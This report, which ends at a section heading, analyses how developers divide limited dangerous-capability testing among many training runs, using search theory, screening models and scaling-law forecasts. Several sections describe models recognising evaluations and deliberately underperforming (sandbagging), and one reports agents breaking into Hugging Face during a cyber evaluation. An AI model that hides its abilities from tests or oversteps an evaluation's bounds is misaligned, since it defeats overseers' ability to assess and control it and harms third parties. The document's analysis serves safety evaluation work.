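# How safety evaluations are allocated across many AI training runs

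## Many training runs, limited capacity to evaluate them

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A thorough test takes specialists weeks, and developers produce far more new versions of their models than they can test that thoroughly. They make most of the decisions about where to direct the testing effort under their own published policies, and regulators have begun to set conditions too. If they allocate the effort badly, a dangerous model can go untested because nobody expected it to be dangerous.

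### Runs, lineages and compute

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The first run, and usually the largest, is pre-training, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and its parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability while being much cheaper to run. During any of these runs, the developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and each is a working model that someone could test, use or steal.

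A lineage consists of a base model and all the checkpoints, fine-tunes and updates derived from it. Distillation makes it less clear where a lineage ends, because the distilled model acquires abilities from a model whose parameters it does not share.

Developers also carry out smaller trial runs to prepare for a final run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and spending in AI, calls these "derisking runs". It estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The runs that the public hears about were therefore a small part of the activity, although the estimate cannot be turned into a count of runs, because it covers one company in one year and some of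 the spending was not on training.

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For pre-training, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the text fragments the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens adds about 6 × 10²⁰, one ten-thousandth as much. Yet the fine-tuned model keeps most of what the base model learned, so the compute of a single run is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. Raw FLOP also miss improvements in method. Effective compute corrects for them: if a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, a run that uses it counts double.

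### What a full evaluation involves

A full evaluation is an in-depth test for dangerous capabilities in which experts try to draw out the model's best performance. It starts from a threshold, a description of the ability that would call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve company policies published by December 2025. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some also cover autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. For example, in the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

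Evaluators combine several tests because no single test can show whether a model has reached such a level. According to METR, Anthropic looked at how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. In cyber evaluations, models try to break into purpose-built systems and retrieve a hidden string of text (a "capture-the-flag" task), or work through a simulated network attack with dozens of steps.

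Elicitation, the effort to find out what a model can do at its best, takes the most resources. Evaluators give the model tools and a scaffold, the software that lets it plan, run commands and try again. They may test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that screen its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also recommends fine-tuning on custom data, because it can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Only seven of the twelve policies METR reviewed stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

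### Why a negative result is weak evidence

Suppose evaluators give a model a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability before they test it, and suppose their evaluation would detect the capability, if present, 70% of the time. They find nothing. Assuming the test raises no false alarms, the chance is now

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%.

With a detection rate of only 30%, the same clean result would leave the chance at about 7%, only slightly below the starting chance. These numbers are invented. Real detection rates are hard to obtain because measuring one requires models already known to have the capability. But there is evidence on two factors that lower detection rates.

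One is weak elicitation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied how many tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, added 11.7 percentage points to the average score. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark each changed by only about 0.3 points. The cyber results matter most here, because all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores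 are only a lower bound on their ability. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that fixed budgets can understate newer models by more than older ones, which would make older test settings misleading for newer models.

The other is evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one; guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that fails to spot a test when asked directly is unlikely to spot it unprompted. Counting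 only the cases where a model voices suspicion gives a much lower figure, but misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).

It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects mixed evidence. In one experiment, researchers adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and safety-relevant behaviour shifted, but in different directions for different models. In another, adding remarks about being tested to open-weight models' written reasoning, or deleting such remarks, had at most small effects on the models' answers. Much of this work also concerns how a model chooses to behave, whereas the narrower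 worry for a dangerous-capability test is that a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A high AUROC shows that a model could tell when to sandbag, but is no evidence that it does. Recognition can still undermine an assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

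### What evaluations cost

The safety budget is the staff time, computing power and calendar time available for evaluation and review. These resources are poor substitutes for one another. For example, if an evaluation requires growing cells, more computing power will not make them grow faster.

Computing is the easiest part to price. One pass of an automated benchmark costs from tens to thousands of dollars. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents unrelated to safety, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and under $45 on each of two small models. In-depth cyber testing can cost far more. Five attempts at each of the institute's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at up to 50 million tokens an attempt, would use at most 17.75 billion tokens per model. This would cost about $266,000 at $15 per million tokens, the rate that *EarthVerse* applied to a mid-priced model. The actual cost would be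 lower, since successful attempts stop early and developers do not pay list prices for their own models. A large developer can afford this for a major release, but repeating it for every checkpoint is harder to justify.

Calendar time also limits evaluations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Outside evaluations also take up the time of the developer's staff, who must set up access and keep it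 secure.

The slowest tests involve people in a laboratory. A model's score on virology benchmarks doesn't establish whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to the internet, and about half of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the trial ran 39 four-hour sessions in which participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, not counting the staff, laboratory, safety training and ethics review.

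The result was inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial's designers had expected roughly 40% and 19%. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the success rate with AI help was an estimated 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI probably helps modestly but could also hurt performance. A firmer answer would require a larger or longer trial.

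The trial's timetable matters more than its result for deciding how to allocate testing effort. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released during the trial, and participants gained access to them partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Participants could switch freely between models, so the main result cannot be attributed to any one model, let alone one training run. A trial like this can test the assumptions behind less demanding tests, but it cannot be required for every training run.

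### Which runs, how deeply, and when

Discussions of evaluation policy often merge three decisions: which training runs to evaluate, how thoroughly, and when. A company that promises to evaluate every model it releases has made only the first decision, and only for released models. It could still spend an afternoon or a month on each evaluation, and its own staff could already have been using the model for six months by then.

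Many rules for choosing which runs to examine start from training compute, including the legal thresholds in several jurisdictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts compute only as an initial filter in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. Used alone, compute can miss small models with harmful abilities and give evaluators too many large, harmless models to examine.

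The depth of an evaluation can vary with the stakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that ordinary query access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability might justify full access to the model's internals.

The timing of evaluations has become more pressing because harm can now occur before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the incident as one reason for slowing the company's training. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

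Testing a model has drawbacks at every stage. Before training there is no model to test, only forecasts and evidence from smaller runs; in August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered such evidence. A test during training evaluates a checkpoint that further training will soon replace. A test before internal deployment, when a developer's own staff or systems start to use the model, comes early enough to protect the company's systems but delays its research. Before release, the model is nearly finished, but little time is left for testing. A 20-day evaluation at that stage may still cover a different version from the one the public gets, because developers keep changing the model while it is being tested.

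All of this draws on the same budget. If a developer has 400 runs a year and enough specialists for 200 team-weeks of evaluation, dividing that time equally gives each run half a week. That is less than the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had and far too little for serious elicitation, so even 400 negative results would provide little assurance. If the developer instead spends four weeks on each evaluation, it can examine only 50 runs, leaving 350 unevaluated.

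The obvious candidates for those 50 are the flagship models and the largest runs. A flagship isn't always a developer's largest run, however. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Most of the other 350 would be routine runs, which their developer does not expect to advance the model's most dangerous capabilities. That expectation may be right for nearly all of them, but a small chance of being wrong about each run adds up over hundreds of runs. Developers can give these remaining models a screening test, a quick and usually automated check that decides which ones get a full evaluation. To keep it quick, developers will usually run it on a small token budget with little elicitation, which are the conditions under which a capable model is most likely to look harmless.

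## Dividing a fixed evaluation budget among runs

Suppose a developer carries out 211 training runs: one flagship with a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, ten major updates with a 1% chance each, and 200 routine runs with a 0.1% chance each. These numbers are invented. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is one minus the chance that all 211 are safe:

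1 − (0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 33%.

The expected number of dangerous runs is easier to work with because expectations can be added, giving 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. Half of that comes from the routine runs, although each is a hundred times less likely to be dangerous than the flagship. The developer has 20 weeks of specialist time to divide among all 211 runs.

### A rule from submarine hunting

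The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had to divide a limited search among areas with different chances of containing a submarine. Bernard Koopman, who worked in its antisubmarine research group, found the best division. His results first appeared in a confidential report and later, publicly, in *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957). *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists some later uses, including the hunt for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) treats the division of any limited effort between two related tasks. This report applies the mathematics to training runs as an illustration, not as a description of any developer's practice.

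The rule needs a curve that relates effort to the chance of success. Let e_i be the weeks that evaluators spend on run i. Cut that time into N short stretches, and suppose each has an independent chance e_i/(Nt) of exposing a dangerous capability, if there is one. The chance that every stretch fails is (1 − e_i/(Nt))^N, which approaches exp(−e_i/t) as the stretches get shorter. Evaluators therefore find the capability with probability

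1 − exp(−e_i/t).

The constant t measures how hard the capability is to find. A search of t weeks finds it 63% of the time, a search of 2t weeks 86%, and a search of 3t weeks 95%.

Now let p_i be the chance that run i has a dangerous capability and L_i the loss if evaluators miss it. The residual risk, meaning the expected harm from dangerous capabilities that the evaluations miss, is

R = Σ p_i L_i exp(−e_i/t).

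The developer wants to make R as small as possible while the efforts add up to a fixed budget B. A little more time on run i reduces R at the rate (p_i L_i/t) exp(−e_i/t). If that rate were higher for one tested run than for another, the developer could lower R by moving an hour between them. At the best division, then, the rate is the same for every tested run. Calling the common rate m/t gives p_i L_i exp(−e_i/t) = m, and so

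e_i = t ln(p_i L_i/m) if p_i L_i is above m, and e_i = 0 otherwise.

The budget determines m. A run whose p_i L_i is below m gets no evaluation time, because even its first hour would remove less risk than an hour spent elsewhere. Every tested run ends up with the same remaining risk, m, however dangerous it looked at the start.

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the same cut-off for Koopman's problem, first for two regions and then for any number. Koopman's problem has a single submarine, so its probabilities add up to one, whereas here they add up to 0.40 and there may be several dangerous runs or none. The algebra still holds because R is just a sum over runs.

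The loss L_i can differ between runs, just as the reward differs between boxes in a similar search problem in Iida (1984). The allocation depends on p_i and L_i only through the logarithm of their product. With t at two weeks, doubling L_i for a tested run adds at most 1.4 weeks to its evaluation. For a run near the cut-off, doubling L_i can determine whether it gets tested at all.

### Twenty weeks for 211 runs

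Set t at two weeks and every loss at 1, so that the residual risk is simply the expected number of dangerous runs missed. If the cut-off lies between 0.001 and 0.01, only the flagship and the ten updates get tested, and the budget requires

2 × [ln(0.10/m) + 10 × ln(0.01/m)] = 20.

This gives m ≈ 0.0050, which is between those limits. The flagship gets 6.0 weeks, each update gets 1.4 weeks, and the routine runs get none. The residual risk is 11 × 0.0050 + 0.20 ≈ 0.255.

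Dividing the time equally would give each run about half a day and leave a risk of 0.381, barely below the 0.40 left by doing nothing. Spending all 20 weeks on the flagship would leave 0.30. The optimal split leaves less risk than either, but nearly four-fifths of what remains is in runs that nobody has evaluated. A larger budget would change this only slowly. Under the rule, the first 4.6 weeks of any budget go to the flagship, further time is split between the flagship and the updates, and the routine runs get none until the budget passes 55 weeks.

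Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, report a much larger gain from concentrating effort, in a different setting. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks, and weighted each task from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. With 50 trials, a method that adjusted to earlier results found 86% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight would have found, while spreading trials equally found 25%. With 700 trials, the two methods found nearly 100% and 81%, so the advantage was larger when trials were scarce. But the score included repeated failures of the same task, which overstates the benefit of concentration for a developer who only needs to find a dangerous run once. Failures were also common, as the agent failed 46 of the 70 tasks at least once. A developer looking for a rare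 capability would get far less feedback.

### Screening the routine runs

Suppose the developer has a screening test that takes 0.02 weeks per run, a little under an hour of staff time. It flags 70% of dangerous runs and 2% of harmless ones. Screening all 200 routine runs costs 4 weeks and produces an expected

200 × (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.1 flags.

Nearly all are false alarms. Still, the chance that a flagged run is dangerous is now

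0.0007/(0.0007 + 0.01998) ≈ 0.034,

which is 34 times what it was and more than three times the figure for a major update. Applying the rule again to the remaining 16 weeks gives the flagship 4.7 weeks, each flagged run 2.5 weeks and each update less than half a day. The residual risk falls to about 0.205, of which 0.06 comes from dangerous runs that the screening test failed to flag. (This treats the expected number of flags as the actual number. Averaging over the numbers that could turn up changes the result only slightly.)

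Screening lowers the total risk here because the time it uses did little to reduce risk in the original plan. Taking 4 weeks away from the flagship and the updates adds only 0.011 to their combined risk. Screening and following up the routine runs removes about 0.0070 of risk per week, compared with 0.0036 for evaluating updates in the original plan. Screening the ten updates too would take another 0.2 weeks and lower the residual risk further, to about 0.147.

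This advantage is fragile. It would disappear if the test flagged 6% of harmless runs instead of 2%, because the developer would have to investigate a dozen flags. It would also disappear if each screen used nearly three times as much of the budget, or if the test caught only 30% of dangerous runs. The last case is worrying because a quick screening test is likely to involve little elicitation.

One way to miss fewer dangerous models is to make the test easier to pass. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with tests of this kind that need few resources. One example, HonestCyberEval, shows a model the section of code where a vulnerability lies. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find vulnerabilities on its own, while a pass is only a weak sign of risk. Such a test should therefore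 miss few dangerous models but raise many false alarms. In the worked example, the false alarms alone would make the screen useless. If it caught every dangerous run but also flagged 20% of harmless ones, each flagged run would have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, which is below the cut-off for any follow-up.

Mougan and colleagues would add further tiers, moving to harder and more resource-intensive tests only when the easy one is inconclusive or points to higher risk. Suppose the easy test catches 95% of dangerous runs and flags 20% of harmless ones, and a second test, at half a day per flagged run, catches 80% of the dangerous runs that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The residual risk is then about 0.185, lower than with the single screen, even though the two tests together take 8 of the 20 weeks. This assumes that the tests fail for different reasons, but a model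 that deliberately underperforms could pass both.

Testing each prompt only a few times can measure the average rate of unsafe answers well and still miss half of the prompts that can produce one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this for prompts rather than training runs. They put 5,694 safety-test prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate test. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe answer in the first test, 790 produced at least one in the second. The overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%.

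They also found that the misses were partly predictable. A model trained on the five-try results ranked the apparently clean prompts, and the top 10% contained 25% of the hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. A developer could likewise look next at unflagged runs that resemble flagged ones, but it would have only about four flagged runs to learn from, most of them harmless, whereas Broadwater and Broadwater had 771 prompts with a failure in the first round.

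### Limits on detection

Engler calls Koopman's exponential curve conservative, because a real naval search is usually more systematic than the random one the curve describes. For AI evaluations, the curve is probably too optimistic. It treats each week as an independent chance of success, but a team that repeats the same methods in its fifth week is likely to miss what it missed in the first four.

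Capabilities also differ in how hard they are to bring out. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, the prompts that failed at least once did so about 28% of the time on average. Five tries would have exposed 80% of them if each had failed at that rate, but exposed only half because many failed far less often. Such variation would also weaken a full evaluation. If t were one week for half of all dangerous capabilities and eight weeks for the other half, a six-week evaluation would miss 24% of them, compared with 5% if t were two weeks for all.

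The principle of equalising the return on the last hour holds as long as returns diminish steadily, even if the curve isn't exponential. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) noted the drawbacks of the exponential form outside military search and extended Koopman's solution to other curves.

A ceiling on detection is more serious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. Suppose no amount of effort can find more than 80% of dangerous capabilities. If the ceiling is the same for every run, it cancels out of the rule and the best division of time does not change. But the residual risk in the plan without screening rises from 0.255 to 0.284, and no budget can reduce it below 0.08.

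The division does change when ceilings differ between runs but, oddly, a run with a lower ceiling gets less testing. For example, if evaluators could find at most half of the flagship's dangerous capabilities because it recognises tests, the rule would cut its evaluation from 6.0 weeks to 4.7. That is the right way to spend testing time, but the chance that the flagship has an undetected dangerous capability would still be more than 5%. The developer would have to address that risk with safeguards rather than more tests.

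### Evaluations with a minimum cost

The optimal plan gives each update 1.4 weeks, and the set-up work alone could use up much of that. Because set-up takes a fixed amount of time, the smooth formula no longer applies, and the developer has to choose among whole evaluations. A workable method is to rank the evaluations by the risk they remove per week spent, then run them in that order until the time runs out.

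Suppose no evaluation can take less than two weeks. The first three two-week blocks on the flagship remove 0.063, 0.023 and 0.0086 of risk. A fourth would remove only 0.0031, less than the 0.0063 removed by the first block on an update. The developer should therefore spend six weeks on the flagship and two weeks on each of seven updates, and leave the other three untested, which gives a residual risk of 0.261. With a four-week minimum, only three updates get an evaluation and the residual risk is 0.276. Both figures are well below the 0.381 from an equal division, so the loss from rounding to whole evaluations is modest. This kind of ranking can go wrong when the next item needs more time than the budget has left, and the developer should then compare a few combinations directly.

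*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a similar ranking, by gain per unit of budget, to choose which models to evaluate under a hard budget. It is closer to allocating tests among training runs than the naval literature is, but it aims to estimate how the best attainable benchmark scores change with training compute. Using about 20% of the full evaluation budget gave nearly the same estimate as evaluating every model. A developer looking for one dangerous run can't expect to reduce testing that much, because a well-chosen sample can reveal the trend and still miss that run.

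### Related runs and shared tests

Training runs aren't independent. Suppose the 200 routine runs consist of ten lineages of twenty fine-tuned models each, and any dangerous capability comes from the shared base model, so all twenty have it or none do. The expected number of dangerous runs is still 0.40, because correlation doesn't affect a sum of expectations. The chance that at least one run is dangerous falls from 33% to 19%, but any dangerous routine runs now come in groups of twenty.

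Much less testing is needed, since one evaluation now covers a whole lineage. If missing the capability in twenty models is twenty times as bad as missing it in one, each lineage counts as a single item with a p_i L_i of 0.02, well above the cut-off. Each lineage then gets about 1.5 weeks under the rule, and the residual risk without screening is 0.202, about the same as under the screening plan.

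The saving depends on how much of the danger the models inherit from the base model. If half of it arises separately in each fine-tuning run, the shared tests cannot detect that half, and the residual risk is 0.246, barely below the 0.255 of the original plan. A developer that wants to test one model in place of twenty therefore needs evidence that fine-tuning added nothing dangerous, which a clean result on the base model does not provide.

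Runs can also be related through a shared training method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer's routine methods are very safe, in which case each run has a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, and a 10% chance that they are not, in which case each run has a 0.91% chance. The average is still 0.1%. If evaluators now find one dangerous routine run, the chance that the methods are not very safe rises to 91%, and the chance that any other routine run is dangerous rises to about 0.8%, eight times what it was before. It makes sense to hold back part of the budget for such a discovery, because it can justify a new plan for all the other runs. Waiting had no such benefit in Koopman's two-region problem. Engler reports that if a first search fails and the searcher adds more effort, the best totals are the same as if all the effort had been available from the start.

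*The Test and Find Model* (Grabchak, Li and Sonin, 2026) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher runs an imperfect test on every one of n boxes and can then pick a limited number for follow-up. The boxes may be related in any way. The searcher uses all the test results to update the probability for each box, then calculates the expected gain from picking it, allowing for the penalty for a wrong pick. The searcher picks the boxes with the highest positive gains, up to the limit. This solution can be very hard to compute because n tests can produce 2ⁿ patterns of results. It also assumes that the tests err independently of one another. A broken scaffold could violate that assumption by hiding the same capability in all 200 routine runs.

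### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule treats the p_i as known, but the value for routine runs matters most and is the hardest to estimate. The table shows how the worked example changes when that value is ten times lower or higher. The screening column assumes that the developer screens the 200 routine runs and then divides the remaining 16 weeks optimally.

| Chance of danger per routine run | Chance that at least one of 211 runs is dangerous | Expected dangerous runs | Residual risk without screening | Residual risk with screening |
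|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.075 | 0.086 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.255 | 0.205 |
| 1% | 89% | 2.20 | 2.03 | 1.11 |

At the lowest rate, screening does slight harm because even a flagged run has only a 0.35% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to merit a follow-up. At the highest rate, screening nearly halves the residual risk. A developer that doesn't know which rate applies should probably screen. Screening needlessly adds about 0.01 to the residual risk, or about 0.04 if the developer also spends weeks following up false alarms, whereas not screening when the rate is highest adds about 0.9.

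There is a general result behind this. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves that a search plan can be the best possible under the searcher's own probabilities and still be less likely than another plan to find the target where it really is. Suppose the one dangerous run is in fact a routine run. The optimal plan without screening has no chance of finding it. Equal division, which looked so wasteful, has a 5% chance, and the screening plan has a 50% chance. Hong also considers searchers who have conflicting estimates. The usual approach is to merge the estimates and optimise once, but this can do worse than drawing up a plan for each estimate and combining the plans. In a safety team that disagrees about where the danger lies, it may thus be better to give each side part of the budget than to average their probabilities. (All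 of this supposes that the danger stays where it is, which is less safe to assume when a regulator does the searching and a developer can guess which runs it will skip.)

The developer's own record does little to show which row of the table applies. If the developer had tested 200 earlier routine runs with a perfect test, it would have found nothing dangerous 98% of the time at the lowest rate and 82% of the time at the middle one. Even at a rate of 1%, where skipping the screening is a serious mistake, it would have found nothing 13% of the time.

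## Predicting which runs will produce dangerous capabilities

A developer that divides its budget by risk needs to estimate the probability that each run will be dangerous, and clean results on earlier routine runs help little with this estimate. The developer could instead use a run's size, its training method and the results of earlier models to forecast what the run will produce. Such forecasts are accurate for a model's average success at predicting text but much less accurate for particular abilities, especially ones that smaller models do not show at all.

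### What scaling laws predict

During pre-training, developers track the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. The average over a large body of text falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, roughly

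loss ≈ E + a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is compute and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. This curve is a scaling law. Developers estimate E, a and b from small runs and extend the curve to the run they are planning. If b were 0.05, a run with ten times the compute would still have 89% of the removable loss, and one with a hundred times the compute would have 79%.

A model's average loss over all text can hide a large change on a small part of it. Suppose one token in a million concerns laboratory work with pathogens, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.000002, far too little to see on the loss curve.

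Researchers can test smaller models on the ability itself, but they often can't extrapolate from the results of hard tests. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that weak models score near zero on such tests, so their scores show no trend. For example, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving each task will score zero on a 100-task test 90% of the time if it gets one attempt per task. A model with a 1% chance will still score zero 37% of the time, so the test could easily miss the tenfold improvement.

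### The dispute over emergent capabilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They claimed that on some tasks, models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then do far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among its examples of emergent abilities. If abilities do appear this way, a developer cannot tell from small runs what a large one will be able to do.

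Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. Suppose each problem on a test has ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each step right solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady progress on individual steps looks like a sudden gain on whole problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from all-or-nothing scores to continuous ones, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token, the apparent jumps became smooth curves.

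A jump that arises this way can still be dangerous. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus needs every step to work, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety. A smooth curve for the individual steps helps predict the jump only if someone has measured those steps beforehand and knows how they combine.

Later work debates what "emergent" should mean. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that an ability is emergent only if extrapolation fails to predict it. It points out that someone who used only large models would never learn whether small ones had the same ability. On that view, whether an ability is emergent depends partly on which models people have tested. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) looks for other evidence of emergence, such as new internal models of computation or a break in the usual pattern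 of scaling. It accepts at most that language models have emergent capabilities, which it distinguishes from emergent intelligence.

The 2026 survey still presents both sides. For someone allocating evaluations, the definition matters less than how well a forecaster could have predicted the ability from the evidence available before the run.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

One approach uses the benchmark results of existing models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected results for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models, these dimensions rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families gain more ability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to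 fit an S-shaped curve relating the dimensions to success on a harder task, then checked the curve against stronger models. The method closely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. It requires no new training, but it works best for models that resemble those in the collection, and a model fine-tuned on unusual data may not resemble them.

Another approach is to fine-tune smaller models on the task so that the ability appears early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning lets weaker models show the ability, and that with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models show it. They fitted a curve to this shift and used it to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the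 compute would have the ability. That might cover a developer's next run, but a run with ten times the compute would be out of range.

Van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models help instead of extra training. One of their methods shows a model the first part of a worked solution, reworded to leave out the final answer. Another shows the solution with a random share of its words hidden. A third adds a stronger model's preferences for each next token to those of the model under test. With enough help, models that fail the original problems begin to solve some of them, and accuracy rises smoothly with both help and scale. In simplified form,

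accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is now the base-10 logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The full version adds a ceiling and a floor, so that accuracy can stay flat until an emergence point and rise after it. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit the equation to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast how a larger model will do unaided.

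One test of the method used Delphi, a series of pre-trained models ranging from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method predicted that score to within 3 percentage points from models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute. Ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Other tests covered four families of released models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Humanity's Last Exam. Across all tests, the median error was 4.3 points with the method and 21 without it.

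This result complicates the dispute over emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps disappear by changing the metric, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing metric and made the task easier. In both cases, the small models had been improving in ways the original test could not detect. Some sudden capabilities are therefore predictable, but only if forecasters have identified the right task in advance and built a graded version of it.

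This method is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities than to school mathematics. The first two kinds of help need a worked solution, and writing one for a biological weapon would create a hazard. The accurate Delphi forecast used the third kind, but it relied on a stronger model that had access to the solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope their method will help safety teams and extend to long tasks for AI agents, but they tested it only on mathematics and exam questions, and all their forecasts were for models that already existed.

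A further limitation, which matters more for routine runs, is that the models in each family differed only in scale, because their developers had trained them in the same way. Many routine runs instead keep the same base model and change the data, the rewards or the training method.

### Gains that training compute misses

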